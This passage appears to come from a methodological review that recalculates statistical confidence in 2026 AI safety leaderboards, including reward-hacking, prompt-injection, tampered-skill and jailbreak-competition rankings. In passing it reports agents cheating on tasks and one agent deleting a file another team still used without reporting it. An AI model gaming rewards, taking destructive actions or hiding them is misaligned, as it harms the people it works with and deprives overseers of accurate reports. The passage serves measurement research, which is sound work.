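|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |

Some instructions asked the judge to assess each claim in an answer separately, and some gave it the role of an expert. These deliberate differences affected the results less than incidental phrasing did. Among instructions with the same structure and role, rewording alone changed DeepSeek V3's rate by up to 20.1 points.

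The ranking was much more stable than the rates. Zhang measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair of models the same way and −1 when they order every pair in opposite ways. The average τ between the 12 rankings was 0.89, so two rankings typically disagreed on about one of the 15 pairs. Strict instructions raise most models' rates together, so much of the effect cancels when models are compared.

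Zhang also reports how often the order of two models reversed when the 400 requests were redrawn, counting a redraw as a reversal if the order under any of the 12 instructions differed from the order under another. Reversals occurred in 84% of redraws for GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in 68% for Kimi K2.5 and Sonnet. These percentages make the rankings look less stable than they are, because a single instruction can cause a reversal. In the original data, GLM-5 had a lower rate than Sonnet under only two instructions, and Sonnet had a lower rate than Kimi under only one. No other pair changed order, apart from ties. Both pairs include Sonnet, which was judging its own answers, but the experiment can't show whether that contributed to the reversals.

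Most of the sensitivity comes from the 100 copyright requests, on which the average unsafe rate varied by 39.6 points between instructions. In every other category, it varied by at most 5.4 points. Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench, so they could account for up to 9.9 of the roughly 12 points by which the six models' average rate varied. A benchmark without such debatable cases would probably be less sensitive.

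When Zhang divided the 12 instructions among three judge models, the average τ fell to 0.74. This design does not separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the wording. The study also has no human labels, so it is unclear which instructions were the most accurate.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight ways of judging harm to the same set of answers from two open models. In one comparison, the choice of evaluator and cutoff changed which model looked more robust.

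### Exchanging prompts and scoring methods

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined five safety benchmarks, all of which base their harm categories on AI companies' usage policies. They paired each benchmark's prompts with each benchmark's scoring method, for 25 combinations, and applied these to 13 open models. Every scoring method scored the same set of answers.

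The ForbiddenQuestions method was so strict that it could hardly distinguish between models. It marked 97% of answers to its own benchmark's prompts as unsafe, while the other four methods marked between 12% and 45% of the same answers that way. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left it out of the rankings.

Changing the scoring method typically moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation was 15.5 points across scoring methods and 9.9 points across prompts. The scoring method had the larger effect for only eight of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the difference suggestive.

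The safest and least safe models barely changed rank. Gemma 2 was always among the three safest, and two models whose refusal behaviour had been removed were always among the four least safe. Models in the middle moved more, and one finance model's ranks spanned nine positions. Sampling error explains part of the movement between prompt sets, but not the differences between scoring methods on the same prompts, because those methods scored identical answers.

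Agreement also depended on the type of harm. The benchmarks ranked models similarly on fraud (average rank correlation 0.84) but not on privacy (0.29). In many of the disputed cases, the model explained a harmful practice without giving usable instructions, or refused but then discussed the topic.

### Why more scenarios do not remove this error

A judge's general strictness affects all scenarios at once, so it does not average out as scenarios are added. If $V$ is the variance contributed by a single scenario and its variants, and $\tau_J^2$ is the variance between equally reasonable judges, the error of a score from one judge is

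$$SE^2=\frac{V}{S}+\tau_J^2$$

Zhang's results indicate roughly how large the second term is. Kimi K2.5's unsafe rate averaged 10.5% across the 12 instructions, close to model A's 12% in the running example, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between instructions. The table uses this standard deviation for model A.

| Scenarios, with 20 variants each | Clustered standard error (points) | Including the judge's instructions (points) |
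|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.0 | 5.7 |
| 500 | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| 5,000 | 0.3 | 4.8 |

The choice of instructions has less effect on differences between models, but it still matters. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was on average 3.7 points above Kimi K2.5's, about the same as the gap between models A and C, but the difference ranged from −0.6 to 6.6 points depending on the instructions. More requests would narrow that range a little, because some of the variation between instructions concerns individual answers and would average out. They would not help if one set of instructions consistently leads to harsher grading of a particular model's style of answering.

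An evaluator can avoid the extra error by defining the score as the unsafe rate under one specific judge and set of instructions. Like a score defined by a fixed list of prompts, this score doesn't support a general claim about which model is safer.

The weights given to different harms can also change a ranking, however many scenarios there are. Yu and colleagues list refusal rates for 20 older models in four categories, along with estimates of how common each type of request is in real use. With equal weights, Claude 3 Opus fails to refuse 15% of requests and Llama 3 8B fails to refuse 17%. When the categories are weighted by how common the requests are, the figures are 29% and 20%, reversing the order, because sexual content then has 86% of the weight. Yu and colleagues say their reweighting preserves model rankings, but this is true only within a single category.

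Benchmark prompts may not resemble real use. Kaur found that prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench were more than three times as similar to one another as to a sample of 9,089 real user queries. That sample represents ordinary use, so the benchmark prompts could still resemble real attackers' requests. If they don't, adding scenarios of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but no more representative of real attacks.

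### Adjacent places on two general leaderboards

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) counts how many pairs of adjacent ranks the data can separate on two general-purpose leaderboards, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. Both rank models by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of a fixed reference model. Ten models answered 500 prompts on Arena-Hard and 805 on AlpacaEval, and each judge repeated its verdicts ten times.

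Ayyagari, who works at Google, then resampled the prompts 20,000 times for each of the nine pairs of neighbouring models. Each resample used only one verdict per prompt, as an ordinary leaderboard does, instead of all ten. A pair counted as unresolved if the higher-ranked model stayed ahead in fewer than 95% of the resamples. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, six of the nine pairs were unresolved on Arena-Hard and four on AlpacaEval. Across all four judges, the number of unresolved pairs ranged from two to seven.

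| Source of variation (judge: Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Unresolved on Arena-Hard | Unresolved on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated verdicts only | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Choice of prompts only | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Both | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

The choice of prompts explains nearly all of the uncertainty. Randomness in the verdicts is enough on its own to leave some pairs unresolved, but the choice of prompts already leaves most of those pairs unresolved. For every judge, randomness added at most one unresolved pair, so a perfectly consistent judge would leave almost as many places in the ranking unsettled.

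Switching judges had a larger effect than rerunning the same one. Ayyagari listed 15 orderings expected from developers' product tiers, earlier leaderboards and similar evidence. Twelve held in all ten runs with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, but only eight held in every run with every judge tested. The bootstrap for a single judge cannot detect error that comes from the choice of judge.

A modest number of tasks can still be enough to rank models whose scores are well separated. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) compares nine models on about 160 accounting tasks. After a correction for multiple testing, 34 of the 36 pairwise differences were significant. The two exceptions were between models adjacent in the ranking, separated by 1.2 and 1.9 points, and three other adjacent pairs passed only narrowly. The correction limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, so it is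 more lenient than Holm's, which limits the chance of any false positive.

Ayyagari's counts therefore apply only partly to safety benchmarks. As Ayyagari notes, they depend on how close the ten models' scores are. Models can differ greatly on safety tests, as they did in RefusalBench, and such large differences are easy to detect. But strong models may all have unsafe rates near zero, where a few failures determine their ranking.

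Arena-Hard's prompts come from real conversations, so resampling them one at a time is reasonable. Doing the same with scenario variants would usually make too many pairs of models look reliably ranked.

### No census of safety leaderboards

Nobody appears to have published a comparable count of how many differences between models on safety leaderboards are within noise. A difference is within noise if its 95% interval, calculated with scenarios as clusters, includes zero. Kaur's power figures show what benchmarks of a given size could detect at assumed rates, not how many published differences are real.

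Published scores alone allow only a rough estimate of how many neighbouring models in a ranking are statistically indistinguishable. *evalci* makes this estimate for a capability test, using the accuracies of nine models on MMLU's 14,042 questions. It treats the models' results as unpaired and describes the resulting count as an upper bound, because pairing could only reduce it. That reasoning assumes the questions are independent. On a benchmark built from scenario variants, clustering could push the true count above that bound.

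A proper census of safety leaderboards would need every model's verdict on every prompt, labelled by scenario. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed public data of this kind for capability tests. Using results from more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, they found that some questions remained correlated even after allowing for the models' abilities. They also point out that many entries are modified copies of a few base models. A safety census would have to allow for this too, because comparing ten versions of one model with ten versions of another gives 100 pairs but far fewer than 100 independent comparisons.

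## Published safety rankings, recalculated

The calculation below uses only published scores and scenario counts, which are enough to bound how certain a ranking can be even without a census. It covers rankings from 2026 that had the published numbers it needs, so they are not a representative sample of safety leaderboards.

### Two limits for each gap

For two models with unsafe rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the unpaired z is

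$$z=\frac{|p_2-p_1|}{\sqrt{[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]/N}}$$

Only $N$ remains to be chosen. If ρ = 0, every run is independent and $N$ is the number of runs. If ρ = 1, all runs of a scenario agree and $N$ is the number of scenarios. The second case gives the highest possible variance for a single score when scenarios are independent, because a scenario's unsafe rate lies between 0 and 1, and a quantity in that range with mean $p$ has variance at most $p(1-p)$.

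Two models are separated at a limit (ρ = 0 or ρ = 1) if z is above 1.96 there. In the running example, A and E are separated at both limits (z = 15.1 at ρ = 0 and 3.4 at ρ = 1), and A and B at neither (1.3 and 0.3). A and D are separated only at ρ = 0 (7.1 and 1.6), so the limits alone don't settle whether they differ. A paired analysis with ρ = 0.4 gave z = 3.7 for A and D, so some pairs separated only at ρ = 0 do differ.

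Both limits ignore pairing, which usually raises z. They also leave out the correction for multiple comparisons, which would raise the threshold.

### Cheating in 25 scenarios

The AI security company Gray Swan opened its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. The tracker ranks 20 models by how often their agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the agent satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software builds. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and filed no report.

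A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios take place in 11 environments and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. If every scenario has at least one variant, each model has at least 125 runs. The total can't be exactly 125 complete, equally weighted runs, because every score would then be a multiple of 0.8 points, and 4.1% is not. The table therefore gives z at ρ = 0 for the minimum of 125 runs, and the number of independent runs per model that would bring z to 1.96.

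Gray Swan's overview and Faisal's article together give 12 of the 20 scores. The other eight scores fall somewhere between these, so those models are closer to their neighbours and even harder to tell apart.

| Neighbouring scores | z at ρ = 1 | z at ρ = 0, 125 runs | Independent runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%) and GPT-6.2 Sol (1.1%) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 8,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (1.1%) and Claude Fable 5.2 (4.1%) | 0.7 | 1.5 | 215 |
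| Claude Fable 5.2 (4.1%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (4.1%) | 0 | 0 | Tied |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (4.1%) and Gemini 4 Neon (8.0%) | 0.6 | 1.3 | 286 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (8.0%) and Claude Opus 5 (14.1%) | 0.7 | 1.5 | 202 |
| Claude Opus 5 (14.1%) and lowest open-weight score (16.6%) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1,600 |
| Lowest open-weight score (16.6%) and Gemini 4 Hydrogen (18.6%) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2,800 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (18.6%) and highest Gemini 4 score (19.5%) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 14,600 |
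| Highest Gemini 4 score (19.5%) and highest open-weight score (44.1%) | 1.9 | 4.3 | 26 |
| Highest open-weight score (44.1%) and Grok 4.7 (50.9%) | 0.5 | 1.1 | 413 |
| Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%) | 0.9 | 1.9 | 132 |

At ρ = 1, no neighbouring pair is separated. At ρ = 0, only one pair is separated with 125 runs (the 25-point jump from 19.5% to 44.1%), and six would be separated with 500. The other five pairs are tied or would need at least 1,600 runs.

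Each of the 25 scenarios is worth 4 points of the score, so Claude Fable 5.2's 3.9-point lead over Gemini 4 Neon amounts to slightly less than one scenario. If the benchmark's designers had replaced one scenario in which Neon always cheated with one in which it never did, Neon would have scored 4.0% and moved ahead. GPT-6.2 Astra, near the top of the ranking, scored 0.8%, the same as a model that cheats in one of five runs of a single scenario and nowhere else.

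### How far the truth is from ρ = 1

The pessimistic limit is wrong for the models that scored 0.8% and 1.1%, because if every scenario were all or nothing, scores could only be multiples of 4 percentage points.

Faisal also quotes one confidence interval from the tracker, 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which corresponds to a standard error of about 1.7 points. At ρ = 1, the standard error would be 4.0 points. The published interval is about as wide as one from 140 independent runs.

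The article doesn't explain how the interval was calculated. If the interval already allows for clustering by scenario, the 25 scenarios provide far more information than the pessimistic limit assumes, and 140 is a fair estimate of the effective sample size for that model. If it treats runs as independent, it is too narrow for a claim about new scenarios, and the true uncertainty is between 1.7 and 4.0 points.

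Even on the favourable assumption that every model had an effective sample size of 140, only two of the 11 pairs in the table would be separated: the pair with the 25-point gap and, narrowly, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The difference between Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon would have a z of 1.4.

Pairing could change that last result. If the two models' scenario averages had a correlation of 0.6, as in the running example, z would rise from 1.4 to about 2.1, just enough to separate them. Pairing would not help at ρ = 1, where all variants of a scenario have the same outcome. Even if Neon cheated in every scenario where Opus 5.5 did, plus one more (the best case), z would be only 1.0 with 25 scenarios.

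Some of the data for a paired analysis already exist. Faisal reports that Gray Swan publishes each model's results in each environment. Anyone could subtract one model's rate from another's in each of the 11 environments and test the differences, weighted by the number of scenarios. Results for each scenario would be better, because an environment's average hides the variation within it. Gray Swan keeps the test items private, but it could publish these results under anonymous scenario numbers, as could MLCommons.

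### Large gaps on the same test

Comparisons between the two ends of the table hold up well. GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.8% and Grok 4.7 at 50.9% have a z of 4.9 at ρ = 1. Scenarios in the same environment may also resemble each other, so a stricter version takes the 11 environments as the clusters. This lowers z to 3.3, still well above the multiplier of about 2.2 that 11 clusters require. (The calculation assumes environments of roughly equal size. If one of them held ten of the scenarios, z would be lower.)

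Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon are also clearly below Grok 4.7 on this stricter test, with z values of 2.9 and 2.5. Gemini 4 Hydrogen is not clearly below Grok 4.7, with a z value of 1.7 despite a gap of 32 points.

The formula is less reliable for GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over the middle of the table because the normal approximation works badly for rates near zero, as it did for model F. At ρ = 1, the pessimistic limit, the formula gives z = 2.1 for Astra against the open-weight model with 16.6%. But in an exact test on whole scenarios, if one model fails none of the 25, the other must fail at least six (24%) for the difference to be significant. So at this limit, only the three published scores above 40% are clearly worse than Astra's.

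The difference between model versions is clear for Google but depends on ρ for Anthropic. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs and its later Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, which gives z = 4.9 even at ρ = 1. Anthropic's cheating rate fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, which, with 125 runs per model, gives z = 2.8 at ρ = 0 but only 1.2 at ρ = 1. Two versions from one developer probably cheat in many of the same scenarios, so a paired analysis could well settle whether Anthropic's improvement is real.

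### AURA-Eval's two halves

AURA-Eval, the agent benchmark by Shang and colleagues, draws on many more source records. Its items fall into two halves, depending on whether there is a safe way to do what the user asks. Each half has about 624 items from the same 152 records, so $N$ for each half is about 624 at ρ = 0 and 152 at ρ = 1.

The edited details are one reason to cluster this benchmark's results by record. Another is that the same record can appear twice, cut off at different points. The designers cut each record off where the risk first appears and ask the tested model to continue. For 54 of the original 157 records, they also made a second version that stops just before the risky action.

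Shang and colleagues give the range of unsafe rates for frontier models and for general open-weight models. A third group, models tuned for safety, is left out here. The endpoints of these ranges allow three comparisons in each half.

| Scores compared | Unsafe rates | z at ρ = 1 | z at ρ = 0 | Separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safe path: lowest and highest frontier | 26.8% and 40.0% | 2.5 | 5.0 | At both |
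| No safe path: highest frontier and lowest open-weight | 40.0% and 57.9% | 3.2 | 6.4 | At both |
| No safe path: lowest and highest open-weight | 57.9% and 82.6% | 4.9 | 9.9 | At both |
| Safe path: lowest and highest frontier | 5.4% and 7.4% | 0.7 | 1.4 | At neither |
| Safe path: highest frontier and lowest open-weight | 7.4% and 12.0% | 1.4 | 2.8 | Only at ρ = 0 |
| Safe path: lowest and highest open-weight | 12.0% and 21.5% | 2.2 | 4.5 | At both |

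When no safe path exists, the division between frontier and open-weight models holds for any value of ρ. The highest frontier rate is 18 points below the lowest open-weight rate.

When a safe path exists, the frontier models can't be ranked, because even the best and worst of them are indistinguishable. The division between the two groups is also less certain in this half. With a ρ of 0.3, the rough value estimated earlier for variants in this benchmark, z for 7.4% against 12.0% is about 2.0, which is at the threshold.

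The order of models within each group is weakly supported. At ρ = 1, two frontier models must differ by about 10 points to be separated, and the whole group spans 13 points, so at most one pair of models adjacent in the ranking can be separated, however many models the group has. At ρ = 0, the required gap is about 5 points, and at most two adjacent pairs can be separated. The open-weight models span 25 points, and at most two adjacent pairs can be separated at ρ = 1.

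These figures are unpaired, although every model answered the same items. If Shang and colleagues applied each redraw to all 20 models, they would get paired intervals for the differences between models with almost no extra computation.

### How large a gap smaller benchmarks need

Rearranging the same formula gives the smallest gap that a benchmark of a given design could detect. Kaur's power audit is similar but does not account for clusters.

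*SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that use "skills", which are reusable packages of instructions, scripts and other files for a type of task. In each test case, the user's request is harmless, but someone has tampered with the skill or the files around it. The benchmark has 155 cases built on 47 tasks, and a script written for each case checks whether the agent took the unsafe action.

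The table shows the gap needed between two models whose unsafe rates are around 30%.

| Test | Results at ρ = 0 | Gap needed (points) | Clusters at ρ = 1 | Gap needed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, reward hacking | At least 125 | 11 or less | 25 | 25 |
| Jin and colleagues | 155 | 10 | 47 | 19 |
| Shang and colleagues, one half | 624 | 5 | 152 | 10 |

*SkillSafetyBench* has about three cases per task, so its two limits differ by a factor of only 1.8. The unknown ρ therefore matters less than in a benchmark with 20 variants per scenario, where the factor is 4.5.

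The true figure for *SkillSafetyBench* is probably nearer 10 than 19. Two cases on the same task share a workflow but have different attacks. For example, one might plant a false reference and the other a compromised program. Such cases resemble two SWE-bench problems from the same repository, where ρ was about 0.04, more than they resemble two paraphrases of a request. Grouping cases by attack may be better than grouping them by task, because an agent that trusts one forged approval may trust them all. Jin and colleagues sort the cases into 30 categories of four to seven cases each.

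They also report different patterns of failure across six risk domains, but each domain has only 25 to 27 cases. Even if all of these are independent, two agents with unsafe rates around 30% would need to differ by about 25 points within a domain to be distinguished from chance, unless a paired analysis narrows the error. An agent's profile of strengths and weaknesses by domain is thus much less certain than its overall score.

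The robot benchmark ForesightSafety-VLA has 66 base scenarios. At ρ = 1, two models with rates around 30% would need to differ by about 16 points to be statistically distinguishable, however many altered instructions and camera images the benchmark includes.

These thresholds account only for error from the choice of scenarios. *SkillSafetyBench* avoids one other source of error by using scripts instead of a judge model. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) takes a similar approach to reward hacking. It plants opportunities to cheat in coding and command-line tasks so that a program can check whether an agent took them. Efroni releases all the environments and the full record of every agent's actions, which is the kind of data that a paired, clustered comparison needs.

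Choosing the right cluster can take some thought even with full data. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests 13 frontier models on multi-step tasks, some standalone and some linked in chains to imitate longer work. An agent's early actions in a chain can affect its later ones, so an analyst should keep a chain's tasks in the same cluster rather than count them as separate observations.

### Scores without a scenario count

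For several other rankings on the tracker, the overview and press coverage give scores but not the number of scenarios. In these cases, the formula can be used to calculate how many independent scenarios would be needed to support a claim.

*AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a report from the Chinese finance site 东方财富网, gives four scores from the tracker's test of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate of successful attacks at 2.3%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 2.5%. The rate is 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Separating the two Gemini models would take about 45,000 independent scenarios, whereas 13 would be enough to separate Kimi from Nemotron.

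The meaning of the 94.3% is unclear, but it is probably the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, since Gray Swan defines its scores for chemical and biological misuse as the "chance of a break within one attempt". Faisal describes it as the share of 15 attempts that succeeded, but 14 successes would give 93.3% and 15 would give 100%. 东方财富网 refers to 15 different attacks. If the 94.3% is an any-failure score, the rate for a single attempt could be much lower.

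On the chemical misuse test, GPT-6.2 Astra has a rate of 1.4% and GPT-6.2 Sol 2.3%. On the biological one, the rates are 2.9% and 3.3%. Telling the two models apart would take about 1,700 independent prompts on the first test and 14,400 on the second. Astra also does better on reward hacking, but leading on all three tests is weak evidence that it is safer. Two equally safe models would finish in the same order on three independent tests a quarter of the time.

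The tracker also lists public competitions in which people try to break the models' safeguards. The November 2026 competition had 4,508 participants, who sent 5.7 million messages. Among the 24 models ranked, the share of attempts that broke the safeguards ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

One person's attempts tend to resemble each other, so the participant is a natural cluster. The average participant sent over 1,200 messages, and only 1,179 people succeeded, about 130 times each on average. If all messages were independent, two models near the overall rate of 2.8% would need to differ by only 0.1 percentage points to be distinguishable. If each participant counted as one observation for every model, they would need to differ by about 0.7 points. Neighbours in the ranking differ by 0.5 points on average, so a typical pair would be distinguishable under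 the first assumption but not the second.

Neither number is a firm limit. The 0.7 figure comes from assuming that each person's attempts on a model either all succeed or all fail. That fits the more than 3,300 people who never succeeded, but most of the others presumably had both successes and failures, which makes 0.7 too pessimistic. But a few very active or skilled participants could produce a large share of the breaks, and people may not have spread their efforts evenly over the models. Both would make the effective number of participants much smaller than 4,508. Only the most extreme imbalance could cast doubt on the difference between 0.3% and 11.4%.

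### Counting the pairs

The table lists the comparisons for which both limits are available. The reward-hacking test appears twice because its result at ρ = 0 depends on the number of runs.

| Ranking | Neighbouring scores compared | Separated at both | Only at ρ = 0 | At neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, reward hacking, 125 runs | 11 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Gray Swan, reward hacking, 500 runs | 11 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
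| Shang and colleagues, no safe path | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Shang and colleagues, safe path | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

AURA-Eval looks better than the reward-hacking test partly because it has six times as many sources, and partly because the comparison uses the ends of each group's range, which are further apart than most neighbouring models. If the table included all 20 models, AURA-Eval would have 19 neighbouring pairs in each half. Most of the added pairs would fall in the last two columns, since few gaps of 10 points fit into these ranges.

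Adding the eight missing models would have a similar effect on the reward-hacking counts. No pair of listed models is currently separated at ρ = 1, and models placed between them could only narrow the gaps.

### How the press presented the order

News coverage of the reward-hacking ranking focused on the two companies at the top. The headline of Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, calls OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models "far less likely to cheat", and the subtitle asks whether this is the end of reward hacking. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian article, has a similar headline and reports, as do Faisal and 东方财富网, that models from the two companies took the first seven places.

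The claim about cheating far less holds against Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at either limit, but not against Gemini 4 Neon, in eighth place. The seventh model scored at least 4.1%, so it is at most 3.9 points ahead of Neon, with a z of no more than 0.6 at ρ = 1. A sweep of the top seven therefore depends on a boundary between seventh and eighth place that one different scenario could have moved. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5, at 14.1%, ranked behind Neon.

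Seven places are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the same 25 scenarios produced all seven scores and models from one developer share much of their training. If the scenarios happen to suit one of the two companies, all of its models benefit.

Faisal tells readers that the confidence intervals are wide and gives the one for Claude Opus 5.5, then adds that "the pattern is clear", which is true of the gap between the top and bottom of the ranking. 东方财富网 gives no intervals in its text and lists the scores to one decimal place.

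Faisal also makes a smaller mistake, writing that GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the system in 0.8% of scenarios. The score is the percentage of runs, and with 25 scenarios, 0.8% would be a fifth of a scenario. Readers who knew that each scenario accounts for 4 percentage points of the score could see that the top few models are too close to rank with confidence.
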